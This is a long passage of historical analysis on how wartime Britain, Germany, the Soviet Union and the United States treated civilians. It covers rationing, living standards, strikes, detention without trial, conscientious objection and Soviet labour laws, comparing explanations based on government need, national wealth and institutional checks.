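In December 1942 William Beveridge, an economist and former civil servant, published the government report *Social Insurance and Allied Services*. He proposed that working people should pay a flat weekly contribution and receive a flat benefit when sick, unemployed or retired, much as everyone had the same butter ration. He also assumed that the state would pay allowances for children, provide health care for all and prevent mass unemployment. According to the New Statesman, people queued to buy the report, and the short version sold about 635,000 copies.

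Beveridge had to explain why Britain should plan for peace before it had won the war. In a passage reprinted in the Socialist Health Association's *Beveridge*, he presented the plan as a contribution to the Allies' common cause, which is close to the participation argument. But he also wrote that government exists for "the happiness of the common man", in war as in peace, a reason that would apply even if the common man had nothing to contribute. He also saw the war as an opportunity, and Scheidel quotes his remark that a revolutionary moment was "a time for revolutions, not for patching".

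Churchill's government hesitated over the Beveridge plan, and in February 1943 more than a hundred MPs, most of them Labour, voted against the government for refusing to commit itself to early legislation. If ministers had seen the plan as a reward for the public's effort, they would have had good reason to promise it at once. Parliament passed the National Insurance Act in 1946, and the following year the Social Security Administration in Washington judged that the act gave effect to most of Beveridge's essential principles.

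By 1946 the government no longer needed a mass army, so its need for people's help cannot alone explain the act. Titmuss and Scheidel both argue that the war changed what people expected from the state, and Scheidel adds that it left governments better able to tax and run large programmes. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that voters' power to enforce a promise mattered as much as the government's earlier need for their help.

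### The same fear in Berlin

Germany's Nazi rulers did not have to win elections, but they remembered 1918, when hunger and strikes spread through German cities and a revolution brought down the monarchy. Many Germans blamed the Allied blockade. Harrison and Voth describe how, because of this memory, the regime tried to make Germany less dependent on imports before the war and was reluctant to ask too much of German civilians during it.

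German rationing began on the eve of war and covered more foods than the British system, including bread from the start and potatoes from April 1942. Farm families were expected to feed themselves, and the authorities graded everyone else's rations by the kind of work they did. At the end of 1944 a family whose main earner did heavy work was still entitled to about 95 per cent of the energy that a similar family had got from the main rationed foods in 1937. If the earner did normal work, the figure was about 86 per cent, and for both families protein fell further than energy.

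Another series in the same study shows that the protection was uneven over time. The average ration for a member of a worker's family fell from 2,445 calories a day in 1940/41 to 1,928 the next year. It recovered to 2,078 in 1942/43, helped by food taken from occupied countries, then fell to 1,671 in 1944/45 as Germany was losing the war. Cuts tended to follow military defeats, which made it harder for propagandists to claim that victory was certain.

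Bombing added to the regime's worries about morale. After heavy raids on Hamburg, angry residents confronted party officials, and Albert Speer feared that a few more such attacks would finish Germany. The government made it a priority to help people who had lost their homes. It set up special staffs to repair buildings and raised the output of furniture and textiles, using labour and materials that could have gone to weapons. Harrison and Voth conclude that fear for morale limited how much the regime could shift from civilians to the war, and that by 1944 German households had little left to give up.

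The limit did not spare civilians much. By 1944 consumer purchases had fallen to 73 per cent of their 1939 level in Germany and 77 per cent in Britain. The German figures are rough, and Overy's estimates suggest an even larger fall. It is also hard to say how much the fear of unrest weakened the German army. War production began to fall in the second half of 1944, when Allied bombers were wrecking the railways, and a government less afraid of unrest could not have armed its troops with coal and steel that the trains could not move.

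The leaders may have had good reason to worry. Harrison and Voth report research on German cities that were bombed at least once. The chance that a resistance group would start operating was 7.6 per cent in a month without bombing and 17.6 per cent in a month with it. This supports the idea that hardship could turn Germans against the regime, though the study measured the effect of bombing, not of smaller rations.

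### Doubts about the British success

In *Austerity in Britain* (2000), the historian Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska questioned how equally people had shared the sacrifice. Shopkeepers kept scarce goods under the counter for favoured customers, and many otherwise law-abiding people bought a little extra on the black market. People with money could also eat in restaurants without giving up coupons. Housewives did the queuing and often gave part of their own food to their husbands and children, so people with equal rations could end up eating quite different amounts.

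Titmuss's own evidence also counts against treating British rationing as proof that the country had come to value everyone equally. He wrote that "rationing by price" had survived alongside rationing by coupon, because richer families still bought more meat, fish, fruit and vegetables. The gap was much narrower than before the war. In Scotland, though, stillbirths fell most among better-off families, which he had not expected and could not explain. This evidence doesn't refute the participation argument, since a government that wants consent needs people to think the system fair enough, and most seem to have thought so.

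The health gains also had causes unrelated to wartime policy. The average mother of the 1940s had grown up in better conditions than the mothers of the 1920s, and she had fewer children, which lowers the risk to each. New drugs saved some lives, and Britain was lucky to escape a serious epidemic. Death rates among older adults had been falling before the war, and by 1942 they had returned to that trend. Titmuss accepted most of this, but he replied that slow changes in family size and mothers' health cannot explain why infant deaths rose in 1940 and 1941 and then suddenly fell. He attributed most of the fall to full employment and better food. That seems reasonable, but full employment came from the war itself, and he had no comparison that would separate its effect from that of milk and school dinners.

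The ideas also predated the war, and the main change in 1940 was a willingness to pay for them. Orr had been campaigning for milk since the 1920s, and schools were already trying to serve more dinners. They served 143,000 a day in 1935 and about 160,000 in 1939. At that pace, the expansion that took less than five years of war would have taken centuries. Meyer traces some of the later welfare state to provision for groups that the South African War and the First World War had drawn attention to.

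### People the war did not need

If governments protect people because they need them, those who cannot work, fight or cause trouble should get less protection. Wartime health care in Britain provides some support for this. The Spectator (1950) describes how hospitals sent patients home untreated when war broke out in 1939, to make room for the huge numbers of air-raid casualties the authorities expected. Some of the patients sent home from sanatoria had infectious tuberculosis, and discharging them probably helped to spread the disease. The Ministry of Health later offered special allowances only to tuberculosis patients who were likely to benefit from treatment. By 1943 the army stationed in Britain had about five times as many doctors per head as the civilian population.

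German office and professional workers were in a similar position. They did not qualify for the heavy worker's supplement, and a 1943 SS report described severe fatigue and marked weight loss among them. The regime still needed their work, so on this view, people whom a government considers useless or dangerous should fare much worse.

The prediction is harder to test when a government needs consent as well as labour. Old people could do little for the war effort, yet Britain raised their pensions. A defender of the view could say that soldiers fight better when the state is looking after their parents. That may be true, but if any protected group can count as necessary for morale, no case could prove the view wrong. To make the view testable, its defenders would have to specify in advance whose discontent a government would have reason to fear.

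Andreski doubted that ordinary people would keep their influence over their rulers. In 1954 he thought that better transport and communications, and the growing advantage of organised armies over unarmed civilians, would make it "fairly easy" to suppress a whole population. Under his theory, rulers who could do that with a small force would have much less reason to share what they had.

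## The view that wealth decided what could be kept

The Soviet government depended heavily on its arms workers and gave them larger rations than most other civilians, yet by 1944 some of them were starving. Their importance to the government does not easily explain this. A simpler explanation is that the country had too little food. On this view, what people kept in wartime depended less on their rulers' motives than on how much their country could produce or buy.

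Rough arithmetic shows the appeal of the idea. In 1938 Britain produced $5,983 worth of goods and services per head, at 1990 prices. A war that took half of that would leave almost $3,000. The Soviet Union, still at peace, produced only $2,150 per head for all purposes that year.

### Why poor economies broke under strain

Harrison argues in a 1998 survey that how far a country could mobilise before its economy collapsed depended more on income per head than on the degree of planning. In a poor country, most people work on farms that produce little beyond what the farmers need. Peasants sell their small surplus to buy manufactured goods. When the factories switch to weapons, peasants have little to buy and keep more of their food, and the country also has fewer goods to export in exchange for food and oil. The cities then run short. A poor state also has fewer of the traders, transport links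 and officials needed to distribute what remains.

In the First World War, the economies of Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany failed in that order, from poorest to richest. China's economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937, although China had more people, more land and a larger total output than the Japanese empire. Britain had less territory and output than Germany and relied on imported food and fuel, but it mobilised more than half of its income without a serious breakdown in food or power supplies.

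Harrison finds the same pattern in the countries Germany occupied. Germany extracted between 30 and 40 per cent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and far less from the farming regions of eastern Europe. It got as much food from France alone as from all the occupied Soviet territory. The comparison is useful because the occupier was the same, but the regions differed in more than wealth. Germany fought a much more destructive war in the east and treated the people there far more brutally, which would have reduced what it could extract even from a richer region.

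A later chapter, *The USSR and Total War* (Harrison, 2005), treats the collapse of a war economy as the result of many individual choices. Each citizen can serve the war effort or look after themselves, for example by stealing food or deserting. Serving becomes less rewarding as more people stop doing it, because output falls and defeat becomes more likely. Stealing is rewarding for the first few thieves, but becomes less so as there is less to take and a greater risk of punishment. It becomes more rewarding again once defeat looks close, because thieves hope that the enemy will let them keep what they have taken.

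A country can tolerate some theft and desertion. But beyond a certain point, each person who gives up makes giving up more attractive to the rest, and the war effort collapses. A rich country starts further from that point because its people have more to defend and it can lose much of its output before defeat looks likely. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union came close to collapse in 1942, though he says nobody can measure how close.

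The Soviet Union put 61 per cent of its output into the war, although the evidence from other poor countries suggests its economy should have collapsed. Italy, about 50 per cent richer per head, never exceeded 23 per cent. Harrison credits the Soviet Union's size, its near self-sufficiency and Allied aid, but also coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and a system of food collection that stopped farmers from withholding grain from the towns. An exception this large matters when there are only six great powers to compare, and it suggests that a poor state could mobilise like a rich one if it could take food from people who needed it. If so, poverty did not stop the Soviet Union from mobilising, but it greatly increased the hardship that mobilisation caused its people.

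### What Britain could buy

The Allied blockade also contributed to Italy's failure by cutting it off from imports, while Britain kept its access to the sea. In *Britain's War Machine* (2011), the historian David Edgerton describes Britain as a very wealthy country whose command of a global production system kept it exceptionally well supplied with weapons, food and oil, according to WorldCat's summary of the book. He rejects the familiar picture of a small island holding out alone. A Times Higher Education review of the book reports that Britain was the world's largest importer at both the start and the end of the war.

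Imports also helped Britain to fight. As the New Statesman (2020) points out, buying food abroad meant that the country had to move fewer men from the battlefield to the land. A poorer or blockaded country had to choose between soldiers and farm workers, which Britain could partly avoid.

How much Britain imported is still in dispute. Edgerton (2023) shows in *The United Kingdom's disappearing wartime imports 1939–45* that, by one official but little-known measure, imports of goods late in the war were more than twice the figure historians usually cite.

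According to HistoryNet's review of the 2011 book, imports of many foods rose during the war. Britain still imported less food in total, which is possible if large falls in some imports outweighed smaller rises in others.

HistoryNet also objects that Edgerton tends to overlook Britain's dire finances, which led the United States to set up Lend-Lease. This limits how much British wealth can explain. Britain's ships, trading links and credit gave it access to the world's food, but it could not have kept paying for everything it used, so for part of the war British civilians lived partly on American wealth.

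### Whether Americans gave anything up

The United States seems the clearest case of a country rich enough to fight without hardship. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change*, concludes that the country overcame its wartime scarcities "without a major deterioration in living standards". Supplies of most commodities exceeded what it had produced or imported before the war. The main exception was rubber, because Japan had cut off the Asian plantations. Americans used about 14 per cent as much natural rubber in 1945 as in 1941, but a new synthetic rubber industry had made up the shortfall by 1944.

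These supplies included what the armed forces used, so they do not show how much reached households. The official consumption figures are more relevant, and show total consumer purchases rising slightly between 1941 and 1943 and faster after that. Robert Higgs, who also made the ratchet argument, thinks these figures are wrong. In *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), he points out that the population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, so even the official figures imply no real change per head between 1941 and 1944. He also argues that the official price indexes missed much of the wartime inflation.

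Suppose a household spends $100 in 1941 and $120 in 1943. If the official index shows that prices rose by 15 per cent, statisticians divide 120 by 1.15 and get 104, so the household appears to be consuming 4 per cent more. But suppose its new shirts wear out sooner, its landlord has stopped making repairs, and it sometimes pays more than the legal price for meat. If maintaining its 1941 standard of living actually costs 25 per cent more, the right calculation is 120 divided by 1.25, which is 96, so the household is consuming 4 per cent less.

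Actual consumer spending per head followed this pattern, rising by 20 per cent between 1941 and 1943. A price index by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz rose by 28 per cent over the same period. Higgs uses this index to adjust for inflation and finds that real consumption per head fell by 6 per cent. The table compares his estimate with the official series for total consumption, with both set to 100 in 1939.

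| Year | Official figure, whole population | Higgs's estimate, per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 100 |
| 1940 | 105 | 104 |
| 1941 | 111 | 109 |
| 1942 | 110 | 104 |
| 1943 | 112 | 102 |
| 1944 | 116 | 102 |
| 1945 | 123 | 107 |
| 1946 | 136 | 126 |

The size of the correction is uncertain. Rockoff and Geofrey Mills estimated that the official index for the whole economy understated prices by 2.3 per cent in 1943, while an index by Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, differed from the official one by 11.1 per cent. Higgs thinks that even the Friedman and Schwartz index, which also covers the whole economy, probably understates the price rises shoppers faced, because weapons prices rose much less than consumer prices. Price Fishback, another economic historian, likewise finds that wartime output rose while consumption did not.

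Rockoff and Higgs disagree partly about which year to start from. Even on Higgs's figures, Americans consumed slightly more per head in 1943 than in 1939, and he accepts that civilians were probably better off on average than in the 1930s. A fall of 6 per cent from 1941 may not count as a "major deterioration". But consumption figures leave out much of what people gave up. The average working week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944, and disabling injuries per hour worked rose by more than 30 per cent between 1940 and 1943. Millions moved to find war work, and many ended up in crowded housing.

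The historian Harold Vatter questioned who should be counted, because the civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944 as men joined the forces, so the same goods were shared among fewer people at home. Higgs accepted the point but found it unsettling that civilians became better off because the government had forced millions of others into military service.

Private investment fell much further than consumption, dropping by 64 per cent between 1941 and 1943, although the government paid for many new factories itself. The United States therefore protected household consumption partly by putting off new civilian buildings and equipment, which a country can do without for a few years more easily than food.

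Income per head cannot explain why Americans fared better than the British. The two countries had almost the same output per head in 1938, yet British consumer purchases in 1943 were about a quarter below their 1939 level. Growth in output is a better explanation. American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, while British output peaked at only about 27 per cent above its 1938 level. The United States started with more unused capacity. Rockoff reports that in 1939, 11.3 per cent of its civilian labour force was unemployed and another 5.9 per cent was in emergency government jobs. He warns against making too much of this, since unemployment had fallen to an average of 6 per cent in 1941, but it was part of the reason output could grow so much. An account based on wealth therefore has to include how much a country's output could still grow, as well as how rich the country was when the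 war began.

### Feeding the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union lost farmland and farm workers at the same time. By November 1942 Germany held territory where 42 per cent of the prewar Soviet population had lived, including the most important farming regions. The army took many of the remaining men and drew about 60 per cent of its recruits from the countryside. Haynes, a historian reviewing two books on the Soviet home front, reports that the agricultural workforce fell from 49.3 million in 1940 to 24.3 million in 1942. By 1945 able-bodied men made up 13 per cent of the workforce on collective farms, down from 36 per cent. The women, children and old people who replaced them had fewer horses, hardly any new tractors and no fertiliser. William Moskoff's *The Bread of Affliction* (1990), as quoted in an online discussion of Lend-Lease, puts farm output in 1943 at 38 per cent of its 1940 level.

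At the lowest point, Soviet living standards were about 40 per cent below their prewar level. In the 2005 chapter, Harrison suggests that Soviet output in 1942 was probably too small both to replace the army's losses and to keep the civilian population alive and its equipment in repair. The government put the army first, and the population shrank. If this conjecture is right, no division of Soviet output could have protected everyone while keeping the army at full strength.

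The state rationed food mainly to people in towns and left most peasants to feed themselves from what remained after it had collected its share. Rations depended on age and how hard a person's work was. Manual workers got more than office staff, who got more than dependants. The historians Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer, who edited *Hunger and War* (2015), argue that these differences mainly followed the body's need for energy. In a review of the book, Hessler (2016) explains that other historians think the government was favouring the people most useful to production.

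The evidence partly supports both explanations. A miner does burn more energy than a clerk. But according to Alexopoulos (2018), another review of the book, the state also gave extra food to senior managers, skilled workers and workers in priority industries such as defence. Bodily need cannot explain all of these extra rations. Workers who missed their output targets could have their rations cut, which left them weaker and more likely to miss the next target. A government that cared only about output would have had reason to avoid this, at least for workers it could not easily replace.

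Hardly anyone could live on the official ration, and people often got less than they were entitled to because of waste, theft and failed deliveries. They grew potatoes on allotments and bought or bartered food at farmers' markets. Some managers diverted supplies to their own canteens and homes, while others moved food to workers who were starving. Haynes notes that people with the least money, power or property to trade gained least from these arrangements. One young cotton worker soaked her clothes in cotton oil at the factory so that her family could suck it out at home.

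Filtzer used regional death records to study mortality in industrial towns that the Germans never reached. From late 1941 to the end of 1942, deaths rose most among babies, old people and the sick, as evacuation and hunger combined with outbreaks of measles and typhus. A second wave peaked in 1943 and 1944 and mainly killed men aged 30 to 59, who died of starvation, often together with tuberculosis. Hessler reports that this combination became the main cause of deaths above the 1940 level in every home-front region except Moscow.

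The second wave included men in the defence industry, the best-fed civilians in the country. They worked long hours at heavy jobs, and the ration system made no allowance for body size, so a larger ration could still leave a man with less than he needed. Women died at lower rates, perhaps because they needed less food. The government had every practical reason to keep defence workers alive, so their deaths are strong evidence for the importance of wealth. The records contain much less about the countryside. Haynes criticises Goldman and Filtzer for giving little attention to peasants, who made up most of the population.

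### Relief from richer allies

Allied aid allowed the Soviet Union to use more than it produced. Harrison estimates that it added about 5 per cent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 per cent in both 1943 and 1944. Most of the food aid went to the army, but it could also help civilians by allowing the government to take less from Soviet farms to feed soldiers. The government could instead have used the saving to support a larger army, so the size of the benefit to civilians depends on what it would have done without the aid. Harrison thinks it would probably have cut both military and civilian spending, and might have cut civilian spending more.

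In his account of collapse, aid also gave people more reason to keep working, because it made defeat less likely and left more to share, so he calls Lend-Lease "stabilizing." Stalin privately told Nikita Khrushchev several times that the country would have lost the war without the aid.

The relief helped, but for many people it came too late or was too small. Goldman and Filtzer find that the Red Army benefited considerably from Lend-Lease only from 1944, when male defence workers were beginning to starve. Some of the help also deprived other people of food. British and Soviet troops had occupied Iran, a major route for Allied supplies, in 1941. When famine broke out there in 1942, the occupying armies still had first claim on food. Haynes reports that the Soviet Union was slow to help the starving areas and exported some Iranian grain to feed its own people.

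### Who went hungry

A country's total wealth does not determine who in it goes hungry. If two people have 4,800 calories a day between them, they can each eat 2,400 and stay reasonably well. If one takes 3,600, the other will slowly starve, although the average has not changed. The poorer the country, the more the division of food matters, because a person who gets less than the average is more likely to fall below what the body needs.

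Soviet soldiers generally received the protein, fat and calories that their official rations promised, even while civilians were starving. The country's total food supply cannot explain that difference, or why labour-camp prisoners ranked near the bottom for food while doing some of the heaviest work. The British Empire presents the same problem. In 1943, Britain's wealth and shipping kept people in Britain fed while the empire's subjects in Bengal were dying in a famine.

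## The view that rights survived where someone could refuse

A country's income is also a poor predictor of whether it will hold elections or tolerate strikes during a war. A fourth explanation is that a right lasts when a body independent of the war effort can withhold something the government wants, such as a vote in parliament, a court's approval or a day's work. Ministers then have to bargain or stay within limits the other side will accept. If nobody can refuse, a right lasts only as long as the rulers find it convenient.

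Churchill made a version of this argument in October 1941, when MPs were complaining about imprisonment without trial. In a speech reproduced by the International Churchill Society (2015), he rejected any comparison with fascist states because ministers were "the servants of the House" and had no effective powers without its support. English lawyers had traditionally put more trust in judges, who could order the release of anyone the government held unlawfully, but Parliament and the courts were not equally effective safeguards in wartime Britain.

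### Elections, and a power Congress would not grant

The United States held its national elections on schedule during the war. The Constitution fixes the terms of presidents and members of Congress, so an ordinary law could not have postponed the elections. In November 1942, with the war going badly in many places, Roosevelt's Democrats lost more than 40 seats in the House and kept only a narrow majority. The new Congress soon cut off money for the National Resources Planning Board, which had been drawing up plans for postwar welfare. Two years later Roosevelt won a fourth term with about 53 per cent of the vote.

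Congress also refused to let the government direct civilian workers. A bill introduced in 1943 would have made most adults liable for war work, and Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944 and again in January 1945. Unions and the main employers' association opposed it. The House passed a narrower bill for men aged 18 to 45 in February 1945, but the Senate rejected the final version in April, when Germany was close to defeat.

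Donald Nelson's remark that there was never an overall shortage of workers suggests that refusing did little harm to the war effort. Still, the president and the heads of the armed forces said they needed this power and did not get it. Their failure to get it is better evidence for the institutional view than the survival of a right that nobody in government wanted to remove.

Britain was due to hold a general election by November 1940. Parliament postponed it by passing an act each year, and voters had to wait until July 1945. The main parties agreed not to fight one another for seats that fell vacant, though independents and a new party called Common Wealth won several of them. MPs could still dismiss the government, and some tried to in July 1942, after the fall of Tobruk in Libya. Their motion of censure failed by 475 votes to 25.

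Parliament's power to bring down the government was too drastic to protect smaller claims. In March 1944 the Commons voted by a majority of one to give women teachers equal pay. Churchill made the issue a vote of confidence, and two days later MPs reversed themselves by a huge margin. Few of them would have brought down the government over teachers' salaries just before the invasion of France.

### Strikes that the law forbade

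In July 1940 the British government banned most strikes with Order 1305. Workers could strike lawfully only if they had reported their dispute to the Ministry of Labour and the ministry had not referred it for settlement within 21 days. The minister, Ernest Bevin, had led the country's largest union, and national union leaders supported the order.

Miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent defied the wartime ban on strikes in January 1942. They had moved to a difficult new coalface and could not meet the manager's target. They said the seam was only two feet high in places. An arbitrator ruled that the target was achievable, the company stopped paying the agreed minimum wage, and the men walked out. The government prosecuted them against Bevin's advice. Magistrates sent three union officials to prison and fined 1,085 men.

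The strike continued, and other pits in the area stopped work for a day in sympathy. According to Dover Museum's *Betteshanger Colliery*, all but nine of the men refused to pay their fines, and the authorities had nowhere to imprison a thousand miners. The minister responsible for mines negotiated with the three officials inside Maidstone prison, and the company agreed to restore the minimum wage. The officials left prison after 11 days. In Parliament, the home secretary, Herbert Morrison, defended the decision to release them as meeting "the British desire for fair play" (Hansard, *Miners leaders imprisonment release*, 1942). Another Hansard entry (1942) puts the official estimate of lost coal at about 21,000 tons.

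Betteshanger was unusual mainly because the government prosecuted so many people. Official figures in Hansard (1946) show how many miners took part in stoppages or lost work because of them.

| Year | Miners involved in stoppages |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 190,000 |
| 1941 | 154,000 |
| 1942 | 252,000 |
| 1943 | 294,000 |
| 1944 | 568,000 |
| 1945 | 244,000 |

Many men appear more than once, and some of the stoppages may have been legal. But by February 1946 the government had brought only 39 prosecutions in coal mining under the order. In all industries, Hansard's *Strikes and lockouts* (1949) records 109 prosecutions of workers, involving 6,281 people, and two of employers.

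In April 1944 Bevin obtained a further regulation, 1AA, under which anyone who incited a strike in an essential service could go to prison for five years. The government never prosecuted anyone under it (TUC library, 1944). The leaders of the TUC, the national federation of unions, had accepted the regulation, but the Labour MP Aneurin Bevan led the opposition to it. A critic in the Commons accused Bevin of "reducing Parliamentary procedure to a farce" by winning over the union leaders first (Hansard, 1944). By then those leaders were almost part of the war administration, and the people who refused were mostly local branches and ordinary miners.

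After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, American unions promised not to strike. In 1943 John L. Lewis led about half a million coal miners in several strikes over pay. The government took over the mines, and in June Congress passed the Smith-Connally Act over Roosevelt's veto. The act made it a crime to encourage a strike in any workplace the government had seized, and required notice and a ballot before strikes in other war industries. The miners struck again in November and won most of what they wanted.

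The same Congress that protected workers' freedom to choose their jobs also restricted their right to strike. The institutional view can account for this only without the claim that independent bodies protect rights in general. A legislature refuses a measure when its members or their voters object to it. Conscription of labour would have affected employers and workers everywhere, whereas the strike restrictions came in 1943, when much of the public was angry with the miners.

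### What judges did with their independence

Regulation 18B allowed the home secretary to detain British people without trial. The original version, from September 1939, required him only to be "satisfied" that detention was necessary. After MPs objected, the government changed the wording to require "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations, or had committed specified acts that endangered the country.

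Morrison's figures, reported in Papers Past's *Detained Persons*, show that by July 1942 the government had detained a total of 1,817 people under the regulation. It had detained 1,335 of them from May to July 1940, when invasion seemed close, and had since released 1,288.

Robert Liversidge, a detainee in Brixton prison, sued to make the home secretary give the grounds for his detention. In November 1941 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him by four judges to one in *Liversidge v. Anderson*. As The Spectator (1941) explained, the majority held that the home secretary only had to act in good faith on an honest belief. The ruling in effect restored the freedom that MPs had made the home secretary give up two years earlier. Lord Atkin dissented, insisting that the laws "are not silent" in war, and Green's *In this country, amid the clash of arms, the laws are not*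 (2021) takes its title from his dissent.

Detainees could still take their case to an advisory committee. One MP pointed out in Hansard's *Defence Regulation 18B* that they had no lawyer at the hearing, and the committee could only make recommendations. But the home secretary, Morrison, usually followed them. According to Hansard, he rejected the committee's advice in 28 of the 291 cases it had reviewed and reported on by the end of June 1942, including 20 in which it had recommended release.

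By April 1944, according to Hansard (1944), 227 people remained in detention. Morrison had to answer MPs' questions about these cases, which may have made him more careful. But the danger of invasion had also passed, and he might have released most of the detainees anyway.

The US Supreme Court gave a clearer refusal in *West Virginia v. Barnette*, in June 1943. Three years earlier it had allowed schools to expel Jehovah's Witness children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. It now reversed itself by six votes to three and held that the state could not force anyone to profess a belief. Patriotic feeling was very strong at the time, though the army was no weaker if a few children did not salute.

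In 1944 the Court also struck down a rule that kept Black people from voting in the Texas Democratic Party's primary elections. Cliff Sloan, who has written a history of the wartime Court, argues that the war "was interwoven with every ruling", Washington Monthly reports. If the fight against Nazi racism helped persuade the judges, they were less detached from the war than the institutional view assumes. That year they also upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the west coast.

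A few famous cases cannot show what courts usually do in wartime. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) therefore examines all 3,344 cases about civil rights, liberties and justice that the Court heard from its 1941 term to its 2001 term. Comparing all wartime cases with all peacetime ones would be misleading, because the judges who sat during wars were on average more liberal and the lower courts had ruled differently. The paper instead matches wartime cases with peacetime ones that were similar in the judges' politics, the lower court's decision, the year and the prominence of the case. It treats the remaining difference in results as the effect of war.

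In cases unrelated to the war, people who claimed a right before the Supreme Court were about 10 percentage points less likely to win during wartime, with estimates ranging from 7 to 16 points depending on the method. The Court has supported such claims about 49% of the time since 1953, so a 10-point drop would leave about 39%. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the effect appeared in all four terms covering the Second World War but was fairly small during Vietnam.

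Surprisingly, in the 134 cases that arose from a war, claimants did about as well during the war as after it ended. Epstein and colleagues suggest that judges in such cases stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress and the president have properly authorised the measure. They developed this idea from the same data, so the data cannot confirm it.

The finding about war cases is also much less certain than the finding about ordinary cases. Only 62 cases remained after matching, and the estimated effect was a fall of one or two points with a standard error of 12 or 13. An effect as large as the one in ordinary cases could easily have been missed. The firmer result still counts against relying on judges to protect rights. The judges had secure jobs and nothing to fear from voters, yet during wars they became less willing to uphold rights in cases unrelated to the fighting.

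### People who refused to fight

British law let people refuse military service on grounds of conscience. Applicants explained their beliefs to a local tribunal, usually chaired by a judge. About 60,000 people applied. The tribunals excused fewer than 4,000 completely and turned down about 12,000. They sent most of the others to civilian work or to army duties that did not involve weapons.

Britain's protection of conscientious objectors is one of the few protections that clearly took something from the war effort, so it looks more like a side constraint than most. But the loss was small for a country with such large armed forces. Parliament had also written the protection into the conscription laws in 1939, after Britain's harsh treatment of objectors in the First World War, so its supporters did not have to argue for it in the middle of an emergency.

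American law made similar allowances but was harsher in practice. About 12,000 objectors worked in civilian camps, mostly without pay, and about 6,000 people went to prison, most of them Jehovah's Witnesses. The Soviet conscription law of 1939 contained no exemption for conscience. German military courts sentenced Jehovah's Witnesses to death for refusing to serve, and the state executed roughly 250 or more of them.

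### Leaving a job in the Soviet Union

*Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost* (1940), from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, translates the Soviet decree of 26 June 1940. The decree made leaving a job without the director's permission a crime punishable by two to four months in prison. Workers who missed work without good reason stayed in their jobs, but a court could take up to a quarter of their pay for up to six months. In practice, arriving 20 minutes late counted as missing work. Managers who failed to report offenders could also face trial.

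A second decree, of 26 December 1941, treated workers in war industries as mobilised. Anyone who left was a deserter, and a military tribunal could sentence them to five to eight years in prison. The government later extended the decree to other industries, including coal, oil, railways, steel and textiles. *Soviet criminal legislation on labor crimes and special features of its enforcement* (Khatanzeiskaia, 2024) gives the prosecutors' count of convictions.

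| Year | Under the 1940 decree | Under the 1941 decree |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,688,526 | none |
| 1941 | 1,803,592 | none |
| 1942 | 1,571,770 | 121,024 |
| 1943 | 1,121,305 | 335,071 |
| 1944 | 1,055,607 | 242,768 |
| 1945 | 1,067,048 | 68,152 |

That is about 9.1 million convictions, roughly 7 million of them for absence or lateness. The justice ministry's count is higher, at about 9.6 million. Some people are counted more than once.

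The figures also overstate how well the system worked. Tribunals convicted many deserters in their absence, and the police rarely looked hard for them. In the Urals military district, tribunals sentenced 22,104 people this way in 1942, and the authorities found 1,422 of them. Many had run away because they had no boots or warm clothes, lived in freezing barracks and had too little to eat.

Factory directors had production targets to meet and too few workers, so they often hid people they were supposed to hand over. When an investigator came for a deserter at one Moscow factory in 1944, the chief engineer had the man taken off the shop floor and hidden in the yard. In April 1943 the chief prosecutor, Viktor Bochkov, told Molotov that so many workers had been convicted that a conviction meant little. He wanted directors to impose punishments themselves, and thought that cutting an absentee's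 bread ration worked much better than a trial. *Listening to the Soviet Union's "Silent" Majority* (Khlevniuk 2023) treats evasion on this scale as a substantial part of how citizens and the state dealt with each other.

Soviet workers did refuse, in a sense, but they had to do it secretly and one at a time. A director who hid a lathe operator one month might report him the next, and no union could use the shortage of workers to bargain for better food or shorter sentences.

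### German courts and a bishop's protest

Germany had many judges and courts, but they gave little protection to anyone the regime wanted to punish. In 1933 the Nazi government had created special courts to try political offences quickly. Defendants had little time to prepare and could not appeal. During the war the government gave these courts many more offences to try, from listening to foreign radio to looting in the blackout, and they passed about 11,000 death sentences. In April 1942 Hitler publicly complained about a sentence he thought too lenient, and the Reichstag confirmed his power to remove any judge who displeased him.

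One judge had already tried to use the law against the killing of disabled people. From early 1940 a secret office in Berlin sent asylum patients to killing centres, where staff gassed them. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg and the legal guardian of many patients, protested to the justice minister, accused one of the programme's leaders of murder and forbade hospitals to send his wards away. The ministry forced him out of his post, and the killing went on.

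A protest by Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, had more effect. In a sermon on 3 August 1941, he described the killings, called them murder, and warned that a state that killed people for being unproductive could also kill badly wounded soldiers. People copied the sermon and passed it around the country. Some Nazi officials wanted Galen hanged, but the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, feared that his execution would turn Catholics in the region against the war, and Hitler decided to wait until the war was won. On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the central gassing programme, which had by then killed more than 70,000 people.

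Historians disagree about how much the protest contributed. Other churchmen had complained privately for a year, and the programme was no longer much of a secret. Its organisers had also killed about as many people as they had originally planned. Public anger probably mattered, given the timing and the regime's worry about morale, but Galen's sermon may have been only the last of several reasons.

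The halt did not save most of those still in danger. The separate killing of disabled children continued. In many institutions, doctors and nurses kept killing adults with overdoses and starvation, which attracted less notice than the buses and smoking chimneys had. Some of the gassing staff later ran death camps in occupied Poland. Estimates of the total number of disabled people killed, including those in occupied countries, start at around 200,000.

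In August 1941, Galen could threaten the regime with the anger of Catholic families whose sons were in the army, because the killing of patients was visible enough for those families to know about it. Once the killers worked more quietly, the church had much less to protest against in public, and the patients themselves had nothing to withhold from the regime.

### Whether the law or the power did the work

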